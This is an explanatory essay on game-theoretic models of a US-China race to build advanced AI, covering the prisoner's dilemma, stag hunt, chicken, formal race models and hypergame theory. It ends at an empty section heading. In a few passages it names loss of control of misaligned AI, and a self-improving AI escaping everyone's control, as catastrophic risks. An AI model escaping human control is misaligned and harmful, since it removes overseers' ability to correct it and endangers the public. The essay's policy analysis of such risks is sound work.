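# When rival states disagree about which game they are playing over advanced AI

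## The AI race and the games used to describe it

An AI race is a contest in which rival states or companies try to develop advanced artificial intelligence first, usually by taking less care so they can move faster. Discussion centres on the United States and China, and often on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Two governments looking at the same technology may disagree about whether the main problem is how to develop it first or how both countries can avoid ruin.

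In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. Critics replied that any country that stopped would lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a ban by one country alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. President Trump had declared in July 2025 that America started the AI race and would win it. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026), by two scholars at the University of Hong Kong, cites that remark among others and argues that "race" is the wrong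 word.

These people disagree partly about what kind of situation the two states are in. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a compact way to describe such situations.

### Players, choices and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Here the players are two states, and each can either race or restrain. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible with less care, and restraining means developing it more slowly and safely. A payoff is how good a player judges an outcome to be, including any fear of catastrophe. The table shows one possible set of payoffs, ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

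| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, so racing is A's best reply to restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so racing is again A's best reply. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it is the best reply to whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had restrained.

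The lower right cell is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing course alone. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that this is why equilibria are stable. The term implies only stability, so an equilibrium can still be bad for every player.

### Four orderings of the same outcomes

The table above is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of two prisoners, each tempted to inform on the other, to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

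Ranking the same four outcomes differently produces other games. Oye (1985) notes in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that when a game is played once, only the order matters. How much better one outcome is than the next does not affect which choices are dominant. Below, "race alone" means that the player races while the rival restrains, and "restrain alone" means the reverse.

| Game | Outcomes, best to worst | Best reply if the rival restrains | Best reply if the rival races | Equilibrium |
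|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both restrain, both race, restrain alone | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | both restrain, race alone, both race, restrain alone | restrain | race | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | race alone, both restrain, restrain alone, both race | race | restrain | one races, the other restrains |
| Restraint dominant | both restrain, race alone, restrain alone, both race | restrain | restrain | both restrain |

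Small changes in how players rank the outcomes can turn one of these games into another. Swapping the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma produces a stag hunt, and swapping the bottom two outcomes of the stag hunt removes the conflict. Bruns (2018) uses such swaps to map how one social dilemma turns into another. A fairly small change in how a government sees the contest can therefore change what it ought to do.

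A government holds the arms-race view if it believes that racing is better whatever its rival does. The corresponding game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides are predicted to race and to regret it.

The stag hunt takes its name from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters surround a stag, and if all of them keep their places they will eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a light meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied this to arms policy. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while others are not, then an arms competition, and last being disarmed while others are armed. Although all the states prefer the same outcome, the game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, because each state does best to match what it expects its rival to do. Once both are racing,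 neither gains by stopping alone. Jervis notes that a hunter might doubt his companions even if they share his preferences, because they might misunderstand the situation, give in to the temptation of a rabbit, or distrust another member of the party. If he voices his doubt, he gives the others a reason to suspect him, which makes cooperation harder. The stag-hunt view of AI is the belief that restraint is best if the rival restrains itself and racing is best if the rival races.

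In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each would most like to keep going while the other swerves, but a collision is worse than humiliation. The expected outcome is that one side races and the other gives way, but the payoffs do not determine which. Jervis observes that a contest can turn into chicken when mutual non-cooperation becomes so harmful that both sides rank it last. Each then has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down. Greater danger therefore does not by itself produce mutual restraint. If racing while the other holds back still looks like the best outcome, a more frightening collision may only make the bluffing more dangerous.

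Restraint becomes the dominant choice when racing alone also looks worse than holding back together, whatever the order of the two middle outcomes. Oye uses the name harmony for games in which self-interest leads to the common good without any agreement. His example is an economist who thinks free trade is best for a country even if every other country puts up tariffs. The equivalent for AI is the mutual-suicide view, the belief that racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does, because it adds to a danger that would ruin both. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, compared this situation in Time in 2023 to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where a sprinter may drown everyone, including himself. A government that sees the contest this way needs no treaty to keep it from racing, though it would still very much want its rival to recognize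 the danger.

### Why the arms race became a prisoner's dilemma

An arms race in ordinary weapons fits the prisoner's dilemma well. Two countries each spend money on arms, neither gains on the other, and both end up poorer, yet whichever stopped would be vulnerable to the other. The Norton primer gives arms races as a standard use of the game, and writers on AI have done the same. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Root (2026), in the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with the prisoner's dilemma. In his first model, the United States and China sabotage each other although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. He adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse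 and misaligned AI, only at the end, and these could create conditions for cooperation.

How well the arms race comparison fits AI depends on where the danger is assumed to come from. With tanks or missiles, each country is threatened by the other's arsenal, and getting ahead offers protection. Grace objected in Time that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case the side that gets ahead has won nothing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the main assumption behind calls for the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. A technology that powerful would make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. States that put survival first would then face what the paper calls a trust dilemma, another name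 for the stag hunt.

Babic and Wong also conclude that the game is a stag hunt, but their argument is weaker. They note that one country's use of AI does not prevent another's, and that cooperation can bring greater benefits than acting alone. Both points may be true, but the second also holds in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint beats mutual racing. The two games differ in whether a state would rather race alone than have both restrain. An argument for the stag hunt therefore has to show that winning is worth less than a shared pause, and gains from trade do not obviously show that. The risk of catastrophe might, and researchers have used formal models of the AI race to try to estimate how large that risk would have to be.

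Oye describes a further possibility, deadlock, in which at least one side prefers a race to mutual restraint. No agreement can then help, because the two sides have no common interest to protect. Oye cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars apply the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken too readily. By this reasoning, an observer who sees conflict should first ask whether the parties want it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock. Players choose safe or unsafe development, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn 1 each. But unsafe play also builds up a player's own risk of losing everything. Without that risk, a safe pair's expected earnings over the whole game are 59/68 of an unsafe pair's. Safety therefore becomes the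 better joint policy once the maximum risk passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent, and below that the players face no dilemma.

### Facts, values and the rival's intentions

The most familiar argument for racing, "If we stop and they do not, we fall behind," fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because restraining alone is the worst outcome in each. Telling the two games apart requires knowing what the speaker's country would do if it were certain that the rival had stopped. The American Enterprise Institute's objection concerned a ban by one side only, so it does not address that case.

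Jervis found an early example of the same gap. In a 1903 British army memorandum, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. He compared three outcomes: Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building. He concluded that building had the advantage. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, so readers cannot tell from the memorandum whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock.

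States' behaviour is no better guide to which game they are playing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation in which racing is the best selfish move. Cities may rush to bring wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, but their rush is not evidence of what the horses contain.

Two advisers who disagree about racing may disagree, among other things, about matters of fact, namely how likely a catastrophe is, how much a slower pace reduces that likelihood, and whether one country's care protects the other. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. Their own model sets the risk from racing at 15 percent. There are no past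 cases to check such figures against, so well-informed governments could hold quite different estimates in good faith, though better evidence could bring those estimates closer.

Evidence does less to resolve disagreements about values. Two advisers might both accept the 15 percent estimate and still disagree because one thinks life under the rival's supremacy would be almost as bad as catastrophe, while the other thinks it would be a bearable loss. Jervis argued more generally that people who agree about the objective situation can differ over how much they will sacrifice for more security.

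He distinguished how highly a state values security from what it expects its rival to do. After the First World War, France maintained a larger army than Britain and was quicker to oppose German assertiveness. By his account, the French both valued security more highly and saw Germany as more of a threat, but an observer could not have told from the size of the army alone which attitude lay behind it.

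A state's estimate of what its rival will do matters in some games and not in others. If racing or restraint is a player's best choice whatever the rival does, the player doesn't need to guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma requires each player to know only its own payoffs, although game theory normally assumes that each also knows the other's. Hypergame theory drops that assumption and deals with players who see different games. In the stag hunt and in chicken, the best choice depends on what the player expects. Expecting the rival to race is a reason to race in the stag hunt but a reason to give way in chicken. Proof that the rival had stopped would reassure a government that holds the stag-hunt view, while one that holds the arms-race view would see a chance to get ahead.

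### Treating a state as one player

Most models have two players, nearly always the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the world has more than two powers but argue that computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated enough to justify the simplification. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also singles out the contest between the United States and China. Using only two players probably makes cooperation look easier than it is, since Oye argues that cooperation gets harder as the number of actors rises. Babic and Wong name Saudi Arabia, France, Israel and India as other countries with AI ambitions.

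A larger simplification is to give each state a single set of payoffs, which means choosing one ranking of the outcomes or averaging several when people within the state disagree. In the American government's dispute over the hydrogen bomb, which Jervis describes, opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain". Jervis adds that pressure from a military-industrial complex can lead a state to value arms for their own sake, which makes racing look better for reasons unrelated to the rival. Private companies do much of AI development, and Grace points out in Time that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, though it matters a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China,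 with a 25 percent fee on the sales, Senator Elizabeth Warren was among those who accused him of selling out national security.

Treating the state as one mind also hides changes over time. Leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis stresses, so a government may be sure that its rival wants restraint today and still prepare for a later leader who may not.

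## What a state must believe for the race to be worth running

Whether a government ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much it expects to gain by winning, how much it expects rushing to improve its chances, and how much harm it expects rushing to cause. Formal models of the AI race quantify these expectations and show when racing is worthwhile.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, competing teams skimp on safety to get ahead. As Roussel and colleagues describe the model, the danger grows when teams know too much about each other's progress, and the harm from a disaster can never exceed the value of winning. Later models remove that limit. In a 2025 RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon also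 object that the 2016 model leaves out the incentives behind each player's decision to invest, and they build their own model around those incentives.

### The racing advantage and the shared cost

In the RAND model, two states are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. Each state chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace (restraining) and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to safety (racing). Exactly one state develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other receives B from adopting the technology later.

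If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained state's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If at least one state races, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. They suffer it even if the restrained state finishes first.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. If both states restrain, each can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A state that races alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 before any catastrophe is counted. The difference of 2.4 is the racing advantage, d:

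d = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The first bracket is how much racing improves the state's chance of winning, here 0.3, and the second is how much better it is to win than to lose, here 8. The advantage of racing is the same against a rival that races, because racing raises the state's chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.5.

Only the gap between A and B matters. If AGI made both countries richer by a further 100, d would still be 2.4. Forecasts that AI will cure diseases or speed up growth are therefore reasons to race only if the winner would prevent the loser from sharing much of the benefit.

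If the rival restrains itself, a state that races gains d but brings on the loss c, so racing is worthwhile when c is less than d. If the rival races, the state bears c whatever it does, so it still gains d by racing. Racing is therefore the dominant choice when c is less than d, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is greater than d, the state's best reply is to do whatever its rival does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs are those of the stag hunt.

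They also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both states earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. With the figures above and c = 1, racing alone brings a net gain of 1.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and each state keeps to one pace until then, mutual restraint is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.16 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development has to earn 1.4 more per round. A government that thinks AGI is close therefore has a stronger reason to race than one that expects a long wait, even if they agree about everything else.

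### When the second racer adds to the danger

The RAND model uses the same c whether one state races or both do. Abraham and colleagues mention that two racers might be more dangerous than one but leave this for future work. The extension below, which is not part of their model, adds a second-racer loss, k, which is the further expected loss that both states bear if both race.

Compared with mutual restraint, a state that races alone then gains d − c, a state that restrains alone loses d + c, and two racing states each lose c + k. The best reply to restraint still depends on whether c is larger than d, but the best reply to racing now depends on whether k is larger than d, because a state that joins the race gains d and adds k to the danger. These two comparisons produce all four games.

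| | k below d | k above d |
|---|---|---|
| **c below d** | prisoner's dilemma | chicken |
| **c above d** | stag hunt | restraint dominant |

In the next three tables d stays at 2.4 and only the estimates of danger change. The first number in each cell is the state's own payoff and the second is its rival's. With c = 1 and k = 0, the state holds the arms-race view:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
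|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **State races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

Racing is better in both columns, since 7.4 beats 6 and 5 beats 2.6. With c = 5 and k = 0, the state holds the stag-hunt view:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | −1.4, 3.4 |
| **State races** | 3.4, −1.4 | 1, 1 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings 3.4 instead of 6, but restraining against a racing rival brings −1.4 instead of 1. With c = 5 and k = 3, the state holds the mutual-suicide view:

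| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | −1.4, 3.4 |
| **State races** | 3.4, −1.4 | −2, −2 |

Only the lower right cell has changed, but restraint is now the better choice in both columns. A state that is already losing the race makes its own position worse by joining in. (With c = 1 and k = 3, the game would be chicken.)

Without k, the RAND model can produce chicken or dominant restraint only under assumptions that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic, such as the slower state being more likely to finish first. With a large enough k, the model produces both games even when haste helps a state win.

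The size of k depends on how a catastrophe would come about. If each racing project had an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a second racer would raise the total risk from 10 to 19 percent, and k would be nearly as large as c. If only the first AGI mattered, and a hurried one was equally dangerous whoever built it, the second racer would add much less. A government can therefore believe that AI is very dangerous and still think that its own decision to race makes little difference to the danger.

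### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

The model of Roussel and colleagues can show how much difference this makes, because the danger in it depends on which state wins. A state that has paused wins safely, but one that has raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, so its safety level, s, is 0.85. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses C if a catastrophe happens. This differs from the RAND model's c, which is an expected loss and so already accounts for the probability of catastrophe. Finally, σ is uncertainty about the technology; when it is small, a modest lead or a little haste nearly decides who wins, and when it is large, the result is closer to a coin toss.

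Two thresholds follow for each state. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let b = (1 − s)/σ be the boost from racing. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × q − 1

and it is the best reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^b − 1) × q − 1

If the two states are equally capable, q is one half, and the formulas give the following values.

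| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Joint restraint is stable above C of about | Restraint pays even against a racer above C of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When W is 1, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −C. The figure of 1.6 then means that the gap between defeat and catastrophe has to be 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. A government that considers rule by its rival no better than extinction sets C at zero and races. One that considers defeat a serious but survivable setback could easily set C above 1.6, and perhaps above 8.9.

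The two thresholds are far apart because the second racer adds little danger. With σ at 0.1, a state that races alone has an 82 percent chance of winning, so the chance of catastrophe is 82 percent of 15 percent, or about 12 percent. If the other state also races, it raises its own chance of winning from 18 to 50 percent, while the chance of catastrophe rises only to 15 percent. With σ at 0.2, a lone racer wins only 68 percent of the time. The second racer then gains less and adds more danger, so the threshold for restraining alone falls to about 2.2. Doubt about whether a sprint would work therefore makes restraint considerably more attractive.

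Roussel and colleagues divide the possible situations into four "worlds". Equally capable states are in Preemption below the lower threshold, where both race, and in Safe Harmony above the higher one, where both pause. Between the thresholds they are in Trust, which is the stag hunt. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap in capability, because a lead makes pausing easier for the leader and harder for the laggard. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. By the formulas, the leader then pauses whatever its rival does once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

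In the model, the safety level s sets both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it adds, so a riskier race is also a faster one. If racing carries a 30 percent risk instead of 15, with σ still at 0.1 and the states equal, the threshold for joint restraint drops from 1.6 to about 0.6. The threshold for restraining against a racer rises from 8.9 to about 21, because a state that holds back would almost certainly lose. A more probable catastrophe would therefore make an agreement easier to keep and a lone pause harder to justify. This result assumes that cutting more corners always adds speed, which may not be true of AI development. Abraham and colleagues point out that haste could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows the leader down.

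### Whether a greater danger stops a race

In the models so far, a large enough danger at least makes mutual restraint possible. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger has no effect on a race once it has begun.

Tan considers two states that are each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss that each state suffers if it is not, and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

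leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose V is 10, π is 0.5, D is 20 and I is 1. The leader's payoff is 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and the follower's is −10. Both are negative, but leading is better by 4. If D doubles to 40, the payoffs fall to −16 and −20, and leading is still better by 4.

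In this example, deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V is more than 22, which puts the leader's payoff above zero. But leading is better than following whenever V is above 2. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the suicide region, where a state rationally deploys a technology that it expects to do it more harm than good. Doubling D raises the top of this range from 22 to 42 and leaves the bottom at 2. Tan concludes that even a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightened everyone, would not slow the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

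The algebra is correct, but it compares only two of the possible outcomes. A follower's payoff is what a state gets if its rival deploys, so the comparison applies only if the rival will deploy. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model, where c drops out of the best reply to a racing rival. Tan acknowledges that Abraham and colleagues describe states that have yet to decide, while he describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. In the example above, if neither state deployed, both would get roughly zero, which is better than −6. A state that could count on its rival to wait would therefore wait too, and the game would be a stag hunt.

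Tan accepts much of this when he discusses monitoring. If a state could verify that its rival could not deploy AGI for a long time, it could go back to weighing costs and benefits and put safety first, even inside the suicide region. He expects the pressure to return near the end of the race, when a trailing state that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence.

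The cancellation also requires that AGI be equally safe whichever state deploys it. If the probabilities differ, the advantage of leading becomes

πV − I + D(π − π′)

where π is the probability that the state's own AGI is safe and π′ the probability that its rival's is. A government that thinks itself more careful than its rival then has an extra reason to hurry, and the reason gets stronger as D grows. Tan calls this the saviour premium and finds the attitude among the heads of leading AI companies. But the same term can also favour restraint. Suppose a state believes that its own rushed system would be safe with probability 0.3 and its rival's with probability 0.5. With V at 10, D at 20 and I at 1, leading is worse than following by 2, and a larger D makes it worse still. That state has something close to the mutual-suicide view. A greater danger can therefore slow a race if a state thinks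 that its rival might hold back, or that its own racing would make a catastrophe more likely.

The opposite belief, that one's own racing makes the world safer, has had influential supporters. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should build a healthy lead and then use part of it for extra safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that this plan assumes China would not go to war to prevent an American victory, and that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. Another difficulty is that each government can believe it is the more careful one, when at least one of them must be wrong.

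### Arguments that racing defeats itself

Supporters of a race expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, which would make A − B very large in the RAND model and so raise d. Katzke and Futerman think it would also raise c, for several reasons. A system that could overwhelm every army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. The system would probably have to improve very fast to leave every rival behind, so there would be little time to develop new methods of control. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would have reason to attack it. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

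All this suggests that c is large, but not that it is larger than d. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. They hold that if war, loss of control or political upheaval has a "non-negligible probability", both states would rather have no superintelligence at all. This conclusion is easier to reach because they assume that states care above all about survival, so victory is worth little beyond the safety it brings. A government that also wanted wealth or supremacy might accept a non-negligible risk to get them.

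Their own example shows how narrow the argument is. The United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and it considers these equally bad. A state that puts survival first would then go ahead, since 10 percent is the smaller risk. If it could be sure that China would not build one, it would stop. The choice turns on what the United States expects China to do, as it should in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman add that the worse a race would be, the less certain each side needs to be of the other's restraint, so verification could be far from perfect and still work. (Oddly, the payoffs they print for their trust dilemma, read in the usual order, make cooperation the better choice even against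 a defector, which is the mutual-suicide view and not the one they describe.)

Katzke and Futerman disagree with RAND partly because the two define restraint differently. Katzke and Futerman mean an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence. In the RAND model, AGI arrives whatever the states do, and a state that joins its rival in restraint still has an even chance of coming second. Roussel and colleagues likewise give two paused states of equal ability an even chance of winning. A government that fears defeat above all would value an agreement that ends the contest more than one that slows it down, so a smaller danger could be enough for it to agree to end the contest.

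In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They argue that a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit. If AI capabilities advance twice as fast, for instance, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Safety tests also lose much of their value if competition keeps anyone from stopping after a bad result. For these reasons they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1.

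Next they question the value of winning the race. A small lead in AI may not bring military dominance, a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and an AI that improved itself very quickly might escape everyone's control. They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the value of mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

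Racing is still never the worse choice in their revised table. It is as good as restraint if the rival restrains, and it yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. A government with the slightest doubt about its rival would therefore race. But the table probably understates their case, because they subtract the danger only from the outcome in which both states race. A single racer could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered the value of racing alone below 3, the game would be a stag hunt, and mutual restraint would be stable.

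A payoff table in which both states choose at the same moment cannot show how one state's choice affects the other's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give more weight to this effect, arguing that in practice a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, by convincing it that the danger of falling behind is real and that mutual restraint is impossible. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that position. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument in 2026, warning that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence but might start if it came to believe that it was in a race.

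That is a strong objection to Tan's treatment of the rival's racing as a fixed fact. It is less helpful to a government that already has good evidence that its rival is racing. It also depends on restraint reassuring the rival, and a rival with the arms-race view would not be reassured.

### One estimate for two governments

Abraham and colleagues assume that both states have the same information and agree on the benefits and risks. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as an objective quantity, although they observe that governments act on their perception of it. They argue from opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes that the perceived cost has been rising. However, they do not estimate how high any government thinks it is, so it is hard to tell how close either country is to a threshold.

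Both papers leave relaxing this assumption to later work. Abraham and colleagues note that countries may perceive the same information differently, which would change their payoffs and their choices. Roussel and colleagues expect that how much each state can find out about the other's beliefs will also matter. Two governments could agree that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, and still disagree because one puts c at 1 and k at 0 while the other puts them at 5 and 3. The first would then see a prisoner's dilemma and the second a game in which racing is never worthwhile. Neither paper works out what happens when two such governments face each other.

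## Hypergames: modelling players who see different games

Game theory normally treats the game as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Toward a Theory of Hypergames* (1977), Peter Bennett dropped this assumption and modelled each player as seeing its own game. *Hypergame Analysis in Multiagent Environments* (Chaib-draa, 2001) traces attempts to model misjudged payoffs back to at least 1956, but Bennett's proposal covered every kind of disagreement while keeping the model fairly simple.

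A perceived game consists of the players, choices and payoffs as one player believes them to be. A hypergame is a set of perceived games, one or more for each player, which need not agree. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, write it as

H = (N, {G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ}), where Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

Here N is the real set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i perceives it. Gᵢ contains the players that i thinks are involved (Nᵢ), the choices that i thinks each of them has (Aᵢ), and how i thinks each of them ranks the outcomes (Rᵢ), including i's own ranking. A player can therefore be wrong about who is playing, what the others can do, what they want, or all three. Hypergames usually need only rankings, so the analyst doesn't have to assign an exact value to an outcome such as a lost war.

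A hypergame therefore lets an analyst give two states different estimates of the danger from AI and still work out what happens when they interact.

### Who knows that the views differ

At level 0 all the players see the same game, so the hypergame is an ordinary game. At level 1 the players see different games, but none of them knows it. Each player assumes its own view of the game is common knowledge, and may think a rival irrational for a decision that makes sense in the game the rival sees. At level 2 at least one player knows that the views differ, and has a view of the game its rival sees as well as its own.

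The number of games grows quickly with the level. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis about a computer program for analysing hypergames, gives it as pⁿ for p players at level n, so two players need four games at level 2 and eight at level 3. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3 because experiments suggest that people's strategic reasoning seldom goes deeper.

War planners sometimes do reason to that depth. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, who extended Bennett's method in the 1980s, treated the Normandy landings of 1944 as a level 3 hypergame. The Allies let Germany learn that they were buying maps of the Calais region. Germany concluded that the invasion would come at Calais, and that the Allies expected to find the German army waiting in Normandy. The Allies knew that Germany believed this, so they landed in Normandy.

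### Solving a hypergame

An analyst solves a level 1 hypergame by solving each perceived game separately, keeping only the choice of the player who perceives it, and combining these choices. If each player's choice is part of a Nash equilibrium of the game that player perceives, the combination is a hyper Nash equilibrium.

*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) opens with a case in which one player sees a prisoner's dilemma and the other sees chicken. Suppose the players are two states, A and B, and each can race or restrain. A sees a prisoner's dilemma, expects both states to race, and races. B sees chicken, which has two equilibria, one in which only A races and one in which only B races, so B might do either. The hypergame therefore has two solutions, one in which A races alone and one in which both race.

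Either outcome surprises one of the players. If B gives way, A sees its rival show restraint, which the prisoner's dilemma had ruled out. If both race, B ends up in a collision, which happens in neither equilibrium of chicken. Hypergame theorists use the term "strategic surprise" for an outcome that a player's perceived game had ruled out.

At level 2, the analyst predicts A's choice by finding an equilibrium in the game that A thinks B is playing, noting B's choice there, and then finding A's best reply to it in A's own game. Sasaki (2014), in *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames*, objects that nothing guarantees B would make an equilibrium choice. B's choice should also depend on what B thinks A sees, which leads to another game below that one, and so on without end. Sasaki therefore assumes that at some depth a player believes everyone shares the same game. From there, the analyst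 repeatedly strikes out choices that could never be a best reply and keeps the rest. Where a player has a dominant choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both methods give the same answer.

### Which errors survive

A player has reason to re-examine its view of the game only when something surprises it. Sasaki and Kijima, in *Preservation of Misperceptions*, illustrate this with a couple who must choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. The boy prefers boxing and the girl prefers music, but both would rather be together than apart.

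Suppose first that he thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she thinks he has no interest in music. He goes to the concert to be with her, and she goes to the boxing to be with him. Both are surprised and learn something. Such an outcome is hypergame-destroying, because the players are unlikely to keep the views that produced it.

Now suppose that she makes the same mistake but he believes she loves boxing as much as he does. Both go to the boxing, as both expected. He never finds out that she would have preferred the concert, and she never finds out that he would have been willing to go. This outcome is hypergame-preserving. Sasaki and Kijima call it a stable hyper Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceived game. The couple could repeat the evening indefinitely, provided that no friend tells one of them the truth and neither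 becomes frustrated enough to ask. (Sasaki and Kijima add that they may be happier this way, since the truth would give them something to argue about.)

Sasaki and Kijima prove that if players misjudge only each other's payoffs, every stable hyper Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the game without those errors. Each player in such an equilibrium is therefore making its best reply to what the others actually do. But if the game has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, a shared misunderstanding can keep the players in the bad one.

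### The fall of France

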